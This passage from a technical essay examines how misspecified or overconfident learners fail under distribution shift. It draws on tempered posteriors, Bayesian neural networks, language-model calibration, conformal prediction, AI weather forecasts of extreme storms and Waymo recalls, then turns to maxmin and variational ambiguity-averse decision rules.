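This result doesn't contradict any theorem, since the learner's total log loss after 63 tosses is within six bits of what the best fixed bias would have scored. But every fixed bias describes this sequence poorly, and the proportion of heads never settles down, so there is no closest model for the posterior to converge to. More generally, some guarantees for misspecified learners still hold if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable distribution. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory that Gelb introduces, described that assumption as unrealistic in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

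The doubling sequence is artificial, and a much simpler learner that always predicts a repeat of the last toss is wrong only once per run. But that learner would be wrong on every toss of the alternating sequence after the first. Discounting old data, a common remedy for drift, also depends on an assumption about what kind of change to expect.

### Whether a learner must be able to simulate the world

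A prior that included both patterns would have a grain of truth in each case and would learn quickly. Gelb's argument is that no prior can do the same for the real world. The world is computationally more complex than any learner inside it, and every hypothesis must be simple enough for the learner to work with. A learner that belongs to the world it models has a further problem, which Gelb calls irreflexivity: a perfect model of the world would have to contain a perfect model of the learner. Kosoy concludes that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because all their hypotheses share that property and together get a probability of one. (In Kosoy's own framework, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of distributions that leaves parts of the world undescribed.)

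A commenter under Gelb's post questioned whether learning requires simulation at all. In the commenter's example, a learner must find out which of two rules assigns a number to every network of points and lines. The first rule gives the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no joins between them. No known efficient method computes either number for large networks. Yet a learner who may choose the network can find the rule with one question by submitting *n* points that are all joined together, because the answer is *n* under the first rule and 1 under the second. The commenter inferred that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole class of hypotheses rather than on how hard each one is to compute.

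The reply under the post accepted the example but described such cases as contrived. To avoid the problem in practice, a developer would need a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that a learner can feasibly search, and that contains an exact description of the universe. The reply called this combination extremely implausible.

That seems right about exact truth. The example is also limited, because a learner that has identified the rule still can't predict the number for a large new network, and decisions require predictions. But the reply doesn't prove enough to support Gelb's argument. Weather services make useful forecasts without simulating every molecule, and a model of the factory that only counted each kind of day would have led to the right maintenance policy. Almost every learner is misspecified, and how much harm this does depends on whether what its models leave out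 affects its decisions.

### Adding models that share a mistake

A Bayesian can aim for a model class rich enough to contain a good approximation to the true distribution. A rich class need not add much log loss. If a learner spreads its prior evenly over a billion hypotheses, its total log loss exceeds that of the best one by at most 30 bits. But Grünwald and van Ommen show that the extra models can do harm if they all make the same false assumption.

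In their main experiment, an output depends on four inputs, and the learner averages over linear models with 0 to 50 inputs. All the models assume that the noise is equally large everywhere. In the data, half of the examples are noiseless, with every input and the output at zero, and the other half have twice the usual noise variance. The learner's models include the true relation between inputs and output, and the noiseless points lie exactly on that relation, so they should be harmless.

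With up to about 100 examples, however, the learner's squared error was about three times that of the best model available to it. It shifted weight to models with many irrelevant inputs, and its predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when the class allowed 100 inputs. When the noise really was constant, the extra inputs did no harm.

The log-loss guarantee held throughout, which partly explains why the learner predicted poorly away from zero. By mixing complicated models, it could make very confident predictions at zero, where half of the data lay. The improvement in log loss there outweighed the worse log loss elsewhere, so the mixture scored better than the best single model on log loss, but this good score did not carry over to another loss.

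The learner could have noticed that something was wrong. Under its own prior, the probability that the mixture beats the true model by *K* units of log loss is at most e^(−*K*), and by about 90 examples it had seen an event whose probability under that prior was less than e^(−30). Any Bayesian can run checks like this, but they can reveal only failures that have already affected the data.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power η, the learning rate:

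posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. In the urn example, where a black ball was twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, η = ½ reduces that factor from 2 to about 1.4, so the posterior weights are 41% and 59% rather than 33% and 67%. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by going through the data in order for each candidate value. It scores each new example by the average loss of the individual models under the tempered posterior, not by the loss of their mixture, which can be lower. In a version of the experiment with curves instead of separate inputs, it chose an η of about 0.4. SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the noise assumption was wrong and was competitive when it was right. Choosing η by standard Bayesian methods did not work.

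Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. Tempering is also less widely useful than their results might suggest. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) that once the posterior has concentrated, all fixed values of η give nearly the same predictions. In the urn with five black balls, an η of 0.1 only means that the learner needs ten times as many draws to become equally sure of the 20-ball hypothesis. Tempering can't make the closest model a good one, but it helps in smaller samples, where the posterior is still spread over many models, as it was in the regression experiment.

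A more recent proposal changes what the posterior aims for. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, observe that, with plenty of data, Bayesian updating finds the weights *Q* that minimize the average divergence of the individual models,

Σ_θ *Q*(θ) × D(*p*, *P*_θ),

and the way to minimize an average is to put all the weight on the lowest entry. Their posterior instead minimizes the divergence of the averaged forecast,

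D(*p*, Σ_θ *Q*(θ) × *P*_θ).

For the fair coin with hypotheses of 20% and 80%, the predictively oriented posterior gives each hypothesis half the weight and correctly forecasts 50%, and the weights stay spread out however many tosses follow. Its proponents compare this to physics, where more measurements that contradict the standard model of the universe's expansion do not make anyone surer of a particular version of that model. The method gives up the simple step-by-step updating of ordinary Bayes and is harder to compute, though McLatchie and Sharrock (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, have since derived an approximation that makes it easier. It still needs models whose mixtures can approach the truth, and no mixture of the 20-ball and 40-ball hypotheses gives black a probability below 22%. It also approaches the distribution of the data already collected,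 which a later shift can make obsolete.

### Inputs that never vary

In the urn and factory examples, the posterior became too narrow. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found a separate problem, in which part of the posterior never narrows. They studied Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many networks whose weights come from the posterior. They closely approximated the exact posterior for small networks, using a computationally intensive sampling method. They then compared the average with a single network trained in the usual way, by finding the weights with the highest posterior density.

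MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has corner pixels that are always black, which the computer stores as zero. The first layer of a network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weight *c* on a corner pixel always multiplies zero and has no effect on any training prediction. The likelihood therefore depends only on the remaining weights *r*. If the prior treats *c* and *r* as independent, then

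posterior(*c*, *r*) ∝ prior(*c*) × [prior(*r*) × likelihood(*r*)],

and the posterior for *c* is the same as its prior. A million more digits with black corners would change nothing. The single network avoids the problem almost by accident. Its training picks the value of *c* with the highest prior density, which is normally zero, so it ignores the corner.

If noise lights up the corner once the system is in use, each sampled network multiplies the new signal by a random weight. Because the networks are nonlinear, the effects of positive and negative weights don't cancel when the outputs are averaged. For example, a common kind of unit outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the corner has intensity 1, the unit has no other input, and the weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average output is ½, whereas the single network's unit outputs 0. Izmailov and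 colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, even if every pixel varies.

The effect can be large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the Bayesian average's accuracy was more than five percentage points higher than the single network's on ordinary test images. But on the most strongly pixelated images, it got 44% right and the single network got 69%. On digits obscured by artificial fog, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten separately trained networks stayed above 90%.

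These results undermine the idea that a more faithful posterior automatically makes a system safer under shift. They don't show that ambiguity neutrality is at fault, since the single network and the ensemble are as neutral as the Bayesian average. The results are also five years old and come from small networks with nearly exact inference. Practical methods usually stay closer to the fitted weights, and Izmailov and colleagues explain that an ensemble avoids the problem because each member sets the unused weights near zero.

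Later work with such methods is more favourable to averaging. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize sleep stages in recordings from ordinary laboratory mice, then tested nine approximate Bayesian methods on five groups of animals that differed in genotype, laboratory or species. Averaging generally improved accuracy and calibration on the shifted data, but brought only modest gains on familiar data. The best methods combined networks from several independent training runs. Sørensen and colleagues still consider it unsettled whether approximate averaging reliably helps under shift. For language models, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which builds a Bayesian approximation into fine-tuning, was the most accurate of the methods compared on five of six shifted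 question sets, and the best calibrated on three of the four sets furthest from its training data. Methods that added uncertainty after training did well near the training data but deteriorated further away.

### Better priors and more varied data

One possible solution to the corner-pixel problem is a prior that suits the data better. Izmailov and colleagues tried one that keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs barely vary. It made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles in most tests.

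In an ordinary Bayesian neural network, an unusual input doesn't change the posterior over weights. But if a feature was constant throughout training and now takes a new value, the training data contain no information about the effect of that change. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, therefore propose a prior that depends on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. To prepare the system for new shifts, they train it on many small random samples of the training set, whose input distributions differ by chance. In their tests, this improved accuracy and calibration under shift. However, a feature that is constant in the whole training set is also constant in every sample, so the system still has to extrapolate when that feature changes.

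The first of these priors makes the network ignore unfamiliar variation, which is right if the variation is fog on a photograph. The second makes the network less confident in its predictions, which is right if the variation is a symptom that no earlier patient had. A developer can't use the training data to decide between the priors, because the data contain no examples of the variation. The developer has to choose on other grounds, and a good choice may well be possible. For example, someone who knows how cameras work has reason to treat fog as noise.

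More varied data are the most direct remedy where developers can get them. If corner pixels sometimes light up during training, their weights affect the predictions and the posterior can narrow. No prior could have replaced the samples that the blood-test startup lacked. But variety helps only along the dimensions that someone thought to vary or that happened to vary. It doesn't help when a relation changes after training, as when the labels flip in March. The system then needs labelled examples from the new conditions, and it may have to act before it has any.

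## Over-confident decisions under distribution shift

A system that must act before it has any labelled examples from new conditions has to rely on the probabilities it already has. Premise 3 was that an ambiguity-neutral system suffers large, avoidable losses by doing so. Finding a wrong probability in a real system does not establish this premise, because a wrong probability often leads to the right action anyway.

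### When a wrong probability changes the action

Suppose that acting gains 1 if the system's judgement is right and loses 20 if it is wrong, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the judgement is right with probability *p*, acting is worth on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 20 = 21*p* − 20,

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 20/21, or about 95.2%. A system that puts *p* at 99% expects to gain 0.79 each time, so it acts. If the true figure is 90%, it loses 1.1 each time. Over a thousand cases it gains 900 and loses 2,000.

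If the loss from a mistake is 1 instead of 20, the threshold drops to 50%, and the same overconfidence does no harm because acting is worthwhile at 90% too. A wrong probability changes the action only when it and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. As the loss from a mistake grows, the threshold rises and less overconfidence is needed to cross it.

The loss in this example comes from an estimation fault, because the decision rule was sound but used a wrong estimate. In a decision fault, the rule fails to choose an action that is better according to the system's own estimates, for instance because it gives too little weight to the harm a mistake would do.

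Ambiguity aversion changes only the decision rule, but it can sometimes make up for a bad estimate. Suppose the system considers both 90% and 99% possible. Under maxmin expected utility, it uses the lower figure, values acting at −1.1, and declines. An ambiguity-neutral system that weights the two figures equally averages them to 94.5% and also declines. If it instead gives 99% a weight of 0.8, its average is 97.2%, so it values acting at 0.41 and acts. If the lowest figure in the set were 96%, both systems would act.

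A loss can therefore be attributed to neutrality only if the average was above the threshold while some distribution the system had reason to consider at the time was below it. The maxmin system avoids such losses, but if 99% was right, it gives up 0.79 every time.

### Language models on unfamiliar questions

Language models can state how confident they are in an answer. Researchers usually check these statements by computing the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Tests of calibration under distribution shift go back to Ovadia and colleagues in 2019.

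*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics problems, then tested them on other mathematics problems and three unrelated question sets: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models nearly always got wrong). The table gives results for two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model. Training rewarded the first only for correct answers and the second, called CALIBER, for accurate confidence as well.

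| Test | Correct answers, first version | Calibration error, first version | Correct answers, CALIBER | Calibration error, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | 0.162 | 82% | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 60% | 0.400 | 58% | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.418 | 57% | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.942 | 5% | 0.399 |

For the first version, the share of correct answers and the calibration error add up to about 99% on every test. A model that stated 99% confidence on every question would produce this pattern. The first version's confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. If each right answer gained 1 and each wrong answer lost 20, a system that acted on every answer would lose about 2.5 per question in mathematics and 19 on SimpleQA.

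These losses are large and avoidable, but they are not evidence against ambiguity neutrality. The model was overconfident on familiar mathematics too, so its developer could have found the problem by testing it on a few hundred held-out questions, then lowered the stated confidence to match its accuracy. An ambiguity-neutral system using the corrected figure would have declined to act.

Before reasoning, CALIBER estimates how often its attempts at a question succeed, and after answering, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right. Training penalizes the squared error of both estimates. The second estimate, which the table reports, was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics, but on SimpleQA the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 40 percentage points. Since only 5% of those answers were right, the model's average confidence can have been at most about 45%.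 How much harm this does depends on how much confidence a system requires before acting. A system that acts only above 95% might have rejected most of the answers.

CALIBER's mathematics results gave no sign of trouble on SimpleQA. A developer who built an ambiguity set from those results alone would have made it narrow, and maxmin would then have led to much the same decisions as an ambiguity-neutral rule. Knowing that factual questions differ from mathematics, and that calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar tasks, gave the developer a reason to widen the set but didn't show by how much. A set wide enough for SimpleQA would have made the system reject GPQA answers whose stated confidence was accurate.

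Some of the overconfidence comes from ordinary training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked two image classifiers and a language model and found that calibration error reached its minimum early, then rose while accuracy barely improved. The usual loss always falls when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct label, so continued training also raises the model's confidence on examples it had been unsure about.

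Developers often correct overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number τ before converting them into probabilities. With two possible answers, a τ of 2 turns 99% into 91%. Developers choose τ using labelled data, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) explains that a value fitted to one domain often does not suit another. Suppose answers at 99% confidence are right 91% of the time on tax questions and 60% of the time on medical ones. A τ of 2 then corrects the confidence of the tax answers, but leaves the medical answers at 91% confidence when only 60% of them are right.

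A system in a new domain usually has no labels, but it can compare its own answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, sample two answers to each question, record whether they agree, and use many such pairs to learn how often an answer would recur. Using that rate as the confidence substantially improved calibration across nine reasoning models and five tasks. However, the method's guarantee covers agreement, not correctness, so a mistake that a model makes at every attempt will receive high confidence.

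### Conformal prediction after a change of settings

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, however bad the model's probabilities are. To get 90% coverage, a developer can take 99 questions with known answers and compute a score for each, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave the right answer. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new question, the set includes every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

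The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, broke exchangeability without changing the questions or retraining the models. They ran eight small language models at three levels of numerical precision (lower precision saves memory) and four temperatures. The temperature is the divisor τ from above, so lowering it makes the probabilities more extreme. They calibrated the threshold under each of the 12 combinations, then always measured coverage at the lowest precision and lowest temperature. The target coverage was 90%, and the table gives averages over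 the eight models.

| Threshold calibrated on | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA | DBpedia-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settings in use | 90.2% | 91.2% | 90.1% |
| Other settings, average | 63.9% | 82.7% | 86.3% |
| Other settings, worst | 50.8% | 78.9% | 82.7% |
| All 12 settings pooled | 68.6% | 81.8% | 86.7% |

For example, suppose a question has two candidate answers, and the right answer's raw score is one point below the wrong answer's. At a temperature of 2, the right answer gets a probability of 38% and a conformal score of 0.62. At 0.5, it gets 12% and a score of 0.88. A threshold of 0.7, calibrated at a temperature of 2, would include the right answer at that temperature but exclude it at 0.5, although the model ranks the two answers the same way at both temperatures.

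The size of the effect was hard to predict. In another comparison on DBpedia-14, which fixed only the precision in use, worst-case coverage ranged from 22% to 89% across models.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a cautious alternative, MaxThr, which calibrates a separate threshold for each combination of settings and uses the highest. This is a worst-case rule over an ambiguity set of 12 distributions. Pooling all the data instead treats the average of the 12 as the true distribution, as an ambiguity-neutral system would. Pooling can guarantee 90% coverage if the combinations occur in the same proportions in use as in the calibration data, but not if the system stays at one combination. MaxThr restored the target coverage in nearly every test.

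In this experiment, averaging failed where a worst-case rule succeeded using only information the developer had beforehand. This result supports Premise 3, but only weakly. A developer who knows which settings are in use can calibrate for them and get the same coverage with smaller sets. MaxThr also protects only against the combinations on its list. Finally, Premise 3 is about losses, but the experiment measured coverage, which is perfect even for a set that contains every possible answer and is therefore useless for choosing between them.

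### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Researchers rarely know exactly what data a large model was trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled this by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and then repeats the step. They measured a cyclone's strength by the pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the records for 1979 to 2015, they deleted every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data.

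They also trained the model on the full records, on records that lacked a random quarter but kept the strong storms, and on two sets that each lacked strong storms from only one ocean. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, for 25 models in all. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, each with a pressure below 970 hectopascals.

For Hurricane Lee, which intensified rapidly in 2023, each version produced 255 forecasts, from five models and 51 slightly different starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full records reached Category 5 strength. Forecasts from the models trained without strong storms all stayed above 980 hectopascals, the pressure of a moderate Category 3 storm. When Sun and colleagues started these models from already strong storms, the models predicted weakening. Yet their forecasts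 of ordinary weather were as good as those of the other versions, so routine evaluation would not have revealed the problem.

This is an estimation fault, and applying a worst-case rule to the model's own forecasts would not have corrected it. Suppose a coastal authority evacuates if there is even a small chance of a Category 5 storm. None of the 255 forecasts reached that strength, so an ambiguity-neutral authority would stay put, and one that planned for the worst forecast would still prepare for too weak a storm. In the Bayesian networks that Izmailov and colleagues tested, random weights at least made the sampled networks differ on unfamiliar inputs. The hurricane forecasts agreed because all the models had learned from the same incomplete records.

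A better ambiguity set would have needed information beyond the spread of the model's forecasts. Models trained without strong storms in one ocean could often predict Category 5 storms there, because their training data included similar storms from the other ocean. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics remained in all the training sets but did not help, since different physical processes drive them. A forecaster who knew some of this physics would have had reason to consider a much stronger Lee.

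### Newer weather models and record-breaking events

More recent AI models forecast severe storms well when their training data include such storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three that produce a range of possible futures instead of one forecast. It compared them on 178 tropical cyclones with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of simulations from slightly different starting conditions.

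For about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025, FGN, a Google DeepMind model, gave a higher probability density to the storm's actual location than the physics ensemble did. It was also better at locating the strongest winds, but it underestimated their strength, and the spread of its forecasts was still miscalibrated. The sample contained only storms that became hurricanes or the equivalent, so the evaluation could not include false alarms about storms that never formed.

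GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, predicted location better than the physics ensemble for 78% of the same 41 storms. Chalumeau and colleagues also scored the forecasts of wind and pressure as a whole and found that both AI models' relative gains over the physics ensemble were larger near cyclones than across the globe.

Newer models also do well on heat and cold beyond local records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the European physics ensemble on 2022 weather over land that exceeded anything recorded at the same place in the same month since 1979. The AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length and every margin over the old record. Their advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking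 heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI ensembles predicted extreme heat better in every region and missed fewer records.

An earlier study found that AI models underestimated how often weather records are broken and by how much. Van Velthoven and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the kind of forecast. A model that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average of the possible futures. Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 44 °C and an 80% chance of reaching 38 °C. The average is 39.2 °C, so the best forecast by squared error shows no record. A city that opens cooling centres whenever the chance of a record exceeds 10% would keep them closed if it relied on this forecast.

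A model that forecasts the whole distribution can supply the 20% figure the city needs. With that forecast, the city would open the centres even under an ambiguity-neutral rule, so it does not need ambiguity aversion to decide correctly. This is evidence against Premise 3, because it shows that a better estimate can remove a loss that seemed to result from too little caution.

Which forecast is better can also depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that the physics-based model it examined predicts record-breaking events much more often than AI models do. The physics model therefore tends to score better on days when an extreme event happened, and AI models score better when false alarms do more harm than misses. The forecasts contained similar amounts of information, and miscalibration caused most of the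 differences in ranking. A user who knows about this kind of consistent bias can correct for it.

These results do not refute Sun and colleagues' findings, because the newer evaluations, unlike theirs, used models as their developers had trained them, with strong storms in the data. A record temperature for one place and month may also be ordinary somewhere else, and Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet could learn from similar events in another region.

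A generative model can sometimes produce events more extreme than those in its training data. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, trained a model on a decade of rainfall in southeast Texas, leaving out 96 periods of the longest and most intense rain, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the first hours of each withheld storm and had it generate 32 continuations. In a typical case, about a third of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real storm's duration and its peak intensity. But they had instructed the model to produce an extreme storm, so the test does not show that it could have warned of one. A model like this could supply candidates for an ambiguity set, but someone would still have to decide to ask it for extreme events.

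Physical simulation may also help estimate how often rare events occur. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 simulated years from a simple climate model and used it to estimate how often severe heat waves occur. Its estimates were wrong even for heat waves that occur about once a decade. The researchers then used the AI model only to identify which of 400 physical simulations were heading towards a heat wave. They duplicated those, stopped some of the others and corrected the probabilities for this selection. The results were accurate for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years. The experiment measured accuracy against the climate model, so it does not show that physical models get the frequency of real heat waves right.

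### Robotaxis, floods and road closures

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in May 2026. On faster roads, a vehicle "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the company filed with the US road safety regulator. On April 20, an empty robotaxi in San Antonio had driven into floodwater at reduced speed. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that nobody was hurt.

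This looks more like a decision fault than the earlier cases do, because the software detected a possible flood and responded, but not strongly enough. The description gives no probabilities or costs, so there are other possible explanations, such as the software underestimating the depth of the water, which would be an estimation fault. The description also does not establish that flooded fast roads were rare or absent in the training data, so the failure occurred in unusual conditions but may not have been due to distribution shift.

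Suppose, for illustration, that driving into an impassable flood is 100 times as bad as stopping. An ambiguity-neutral system should then stop whenever the probability that the road is impassable exceeds 1%. If the software's estimate was 10%, expected value already favoured stopping, and the remedy would be to correct how bad the existing rule takes each outcome to be, rather than to add ambiguity aversion.

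Ambiguity aversion would matter if the estimate were 0.5%, with a plausible range from 0.1% to 5%. Driving on has an expected loss of 0.5, so an ambiguity-neutral system continues. At the top of the range the expected loss is 5, so a maxmin system stops. But stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because another vehicle may hit the stationary car. If the worst case for stopping is a loss of 10, the maxmin system drives on too. A worst-case rule has to consider the worst case for every option, including the one that looks cautious.

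Waymo's interim measures resembled a worst-case rule for the whole fleet. TTNews, a transport news service, reported that the company limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur and temporarily suspended its service in San Antonio. These limits apply whether or not the software recognizes a flood, but they also rule out trips on roads that turn out to be dry.

A second recall, in June 2026, involved a different fault. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the software could not recognize construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, and several vehicles in San Francisco and Phoenix drove into closed areas. If the software assigned no probability to a closure, a better rule for weighing its estimates would not have helped. The ambiguity set would have had to include closures the software could not detect. An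 engineer who knew about this weakness could have added them, for example by keeping the cars off freeways with announced roadworks.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles on November 30 after robotaxis again entered closed freeway lanes. The company had known for months that its software could miss closures, so it had good reason to account for them. Waymo issued a separate recall that day because vehicles did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls establish that these failures happened but not how often per mile, so they cannot show whether a more cautious rule would have been worth the journeys it prevented.

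## Decision rules that are averse to ambiguity

Suppose that a trained system can either act on its own judgement or defer to a person. Acting pays 10 if conditions still match training and −20 if they have shifted, and deferring pays 2 in both cases. The system gives a match a weight of 0.9, so an ambiguity-neutral rule values acting at

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7,

and the system acts, as it would with any weight above about 73%. Economists have developed several rules under which doubt about the 0.9 also counts against acting. Whether such caution has an acceptable cost, as Premise 4 requires, depends partly on the rule, because the rules respond to different kinds of doubt and can disagree even about a choice as simple as this one.

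### Maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maxmin expected utility its axioms in 1989. The rule values an act *f* at

*V*(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

where *C* is a closed and convex ambiguity set. If the system can't exclude any weight on a match between 0 and 1, the lowest value of acting is −20, so it defers. If it is sure that the weight is at least 0.8, the lowest value is 4, so it acts. The best estimate of 0.9 plays no part in either calculation. Bariletto and colleagues point out that the size of the set reflects both how little the decision-maker knows and how cautious it is, so a large set can mean either.

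Under the independence axiom, mixing the same act into two options never changes their ranking. Maxmin weakens this to certainty independence, which requires the ranking to stay the same only when the act mixed in is a sure payoff (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, 2025). A sure payoff gives no reason to change the ranking because it can't offset the uncertainty in either option, as a bet on tails can for a bet on heads. The aversion to ambiguity comes from another axiom, under which someone who is indifferent between two acts must like any mixture of them at least as much as either one alone.

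### Variational preferences and the exponential formula

Maxmin either gives a distribution full consideration or ignores it. In 2006, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini axiomatized a more gradual rule, called variational preferences, which considers every distribution but penalizes the less plausible ones:

*V*(*f*) = min over all *p* of [Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) + *c*(*p*)].

The penalty *c*(*p*) is never negative, and it is zero for at least one distribution. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the ambiguity set and infinite outside it.

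The best-known penalty comes from Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted ideas from control theory for macroeconomics. In their multiplier form, the penalty on a distribution *p* is λ × D(*p*, *q*), where *q* is a reference distribution, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ is a positive number. A low λ means a small penalty for departing from the reference, so it represents little trust in the reference.

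This minimum has a simple formula. Write *u*(*s*) for the utility of the act in state *s*, and define

*Z* = Σ *q*(*s*) × e^(−*u*(*s*)/λ) and *p*\*(*s*) = *q*(*s*) × e^(−*u*(*s*)/λ) / *Z*.

The distribution *p*\* is the reference tilted towards bad outcomes. Taking logarithms of its definition and rearranging gives

*u*(*s*) = −λ log *Z* − λ log[*p*\*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)].

Substituting this into the expression to be minimized makes the terms in *q* cancel, which leaves

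Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*) + λ D(*p*, *q*) = −λ log *Z* + λ D(*p*, *p*\*).

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The minimum is therefore at *p* = *p*\*, and

*V*(*f*) = −λ log Σ *q*(*s*) × e^(−*u*(*s*)/λ).

When λ is 10, acting is worth −10 × log(0.9 × e^(−1) + 0.1 × e^2), or about −0.7. The table lists the results for other values of λ, along with the chance of a shift under *p*\*.

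| λ | Chance of a shift under *p*\* | Value of acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | −17.7 | defer |
| 10 | 69% | −0.7 | defer |
| 15 | 45% | 2.6 | act |
| 100 | 13% | 6.6 | act |

As λ grows, the rule approaches neutrality. For large λ, e^(−*u*/λ) is close to 1 − *u*/λ, so *Z* is close to 1 − E[*u*]/λ, where E[*u*] is the expected utility. The value −λ log *Z* therefore approaches E[*u*], which is 7 here.

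As λ falls towards zero, the worst outcome dominates the sum. Let *m* be the lowest utility and *r* its probability under the reference distribution *q*. Then *Z* lies between *r* × e^(−*m*/λ) and e^(−*m*/λ), so the value of the act lies between *m* and *m* + λ log(1/*r*) and approaches *m*. This limit is maxmin with an ambiguity set that contains every distribution over the outcomes with positive probability under *q*.

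Outcomes to which *q* gives zero probability have no effect at any λ, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives them positive probability. If the reference gives a shift no chance, acting is worth 10 at every λ. Even if it gives the shift a chance of one in a thousand, the value of acting falls only to 9.8 when λ is 10. The multiplier form can therefore make up for a reference that somewhat understates a danger, but not for one that rules it out.

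A penalty can also lead to a different decision from a hard limit. At λ = 15, *p*\* has a divergence of 0.41 from the reference. Under a maxmin rule that admitted every distribution within that divergence, the system would use the same 45% chance of a shift, but it would value acting at −3.5 and defer. The multiplier form adds the penalty of 6.1 to that value, so the system acts.

The meaning of λ also depends on the penalty. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that with the Gini index as the penalty, the rule often reduces to expected utility minus the variance divided by 2λ. The utility of acting has a variance of 81, so at λ = 10 acting is worth 7 − 4.05 = 2.95, and the system acts where it would have deferred under the Kullback-Leibler penalty. A developer can't determine from the training data which penalty or λ to use.

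Variational preferences can also make a system more cautious when the stakes rise. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether the system's choice counts, and that the payoff is 0 if it doesn't. This halves all the expected payoffs, so acting pays 5 or −10 and deferring pays 1. Under maxmin, the values of both options also halve, so the choice stays the same. Under the multiplier form with λ at 10, acting is now worth 2.0 and deferring is worth 1, so a system that deferred at full stakes acts at half stakes.

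That reversal violates certainty independence. Variational preferences satisfy only weak certainty independence: if two options are each mixed with the same sure payoff, replacing that payoff with another at the same odds never changes how the mixtures rank. Adding a fixed bonus to every payoff therefore doesn't change the choice.

### The smooth model

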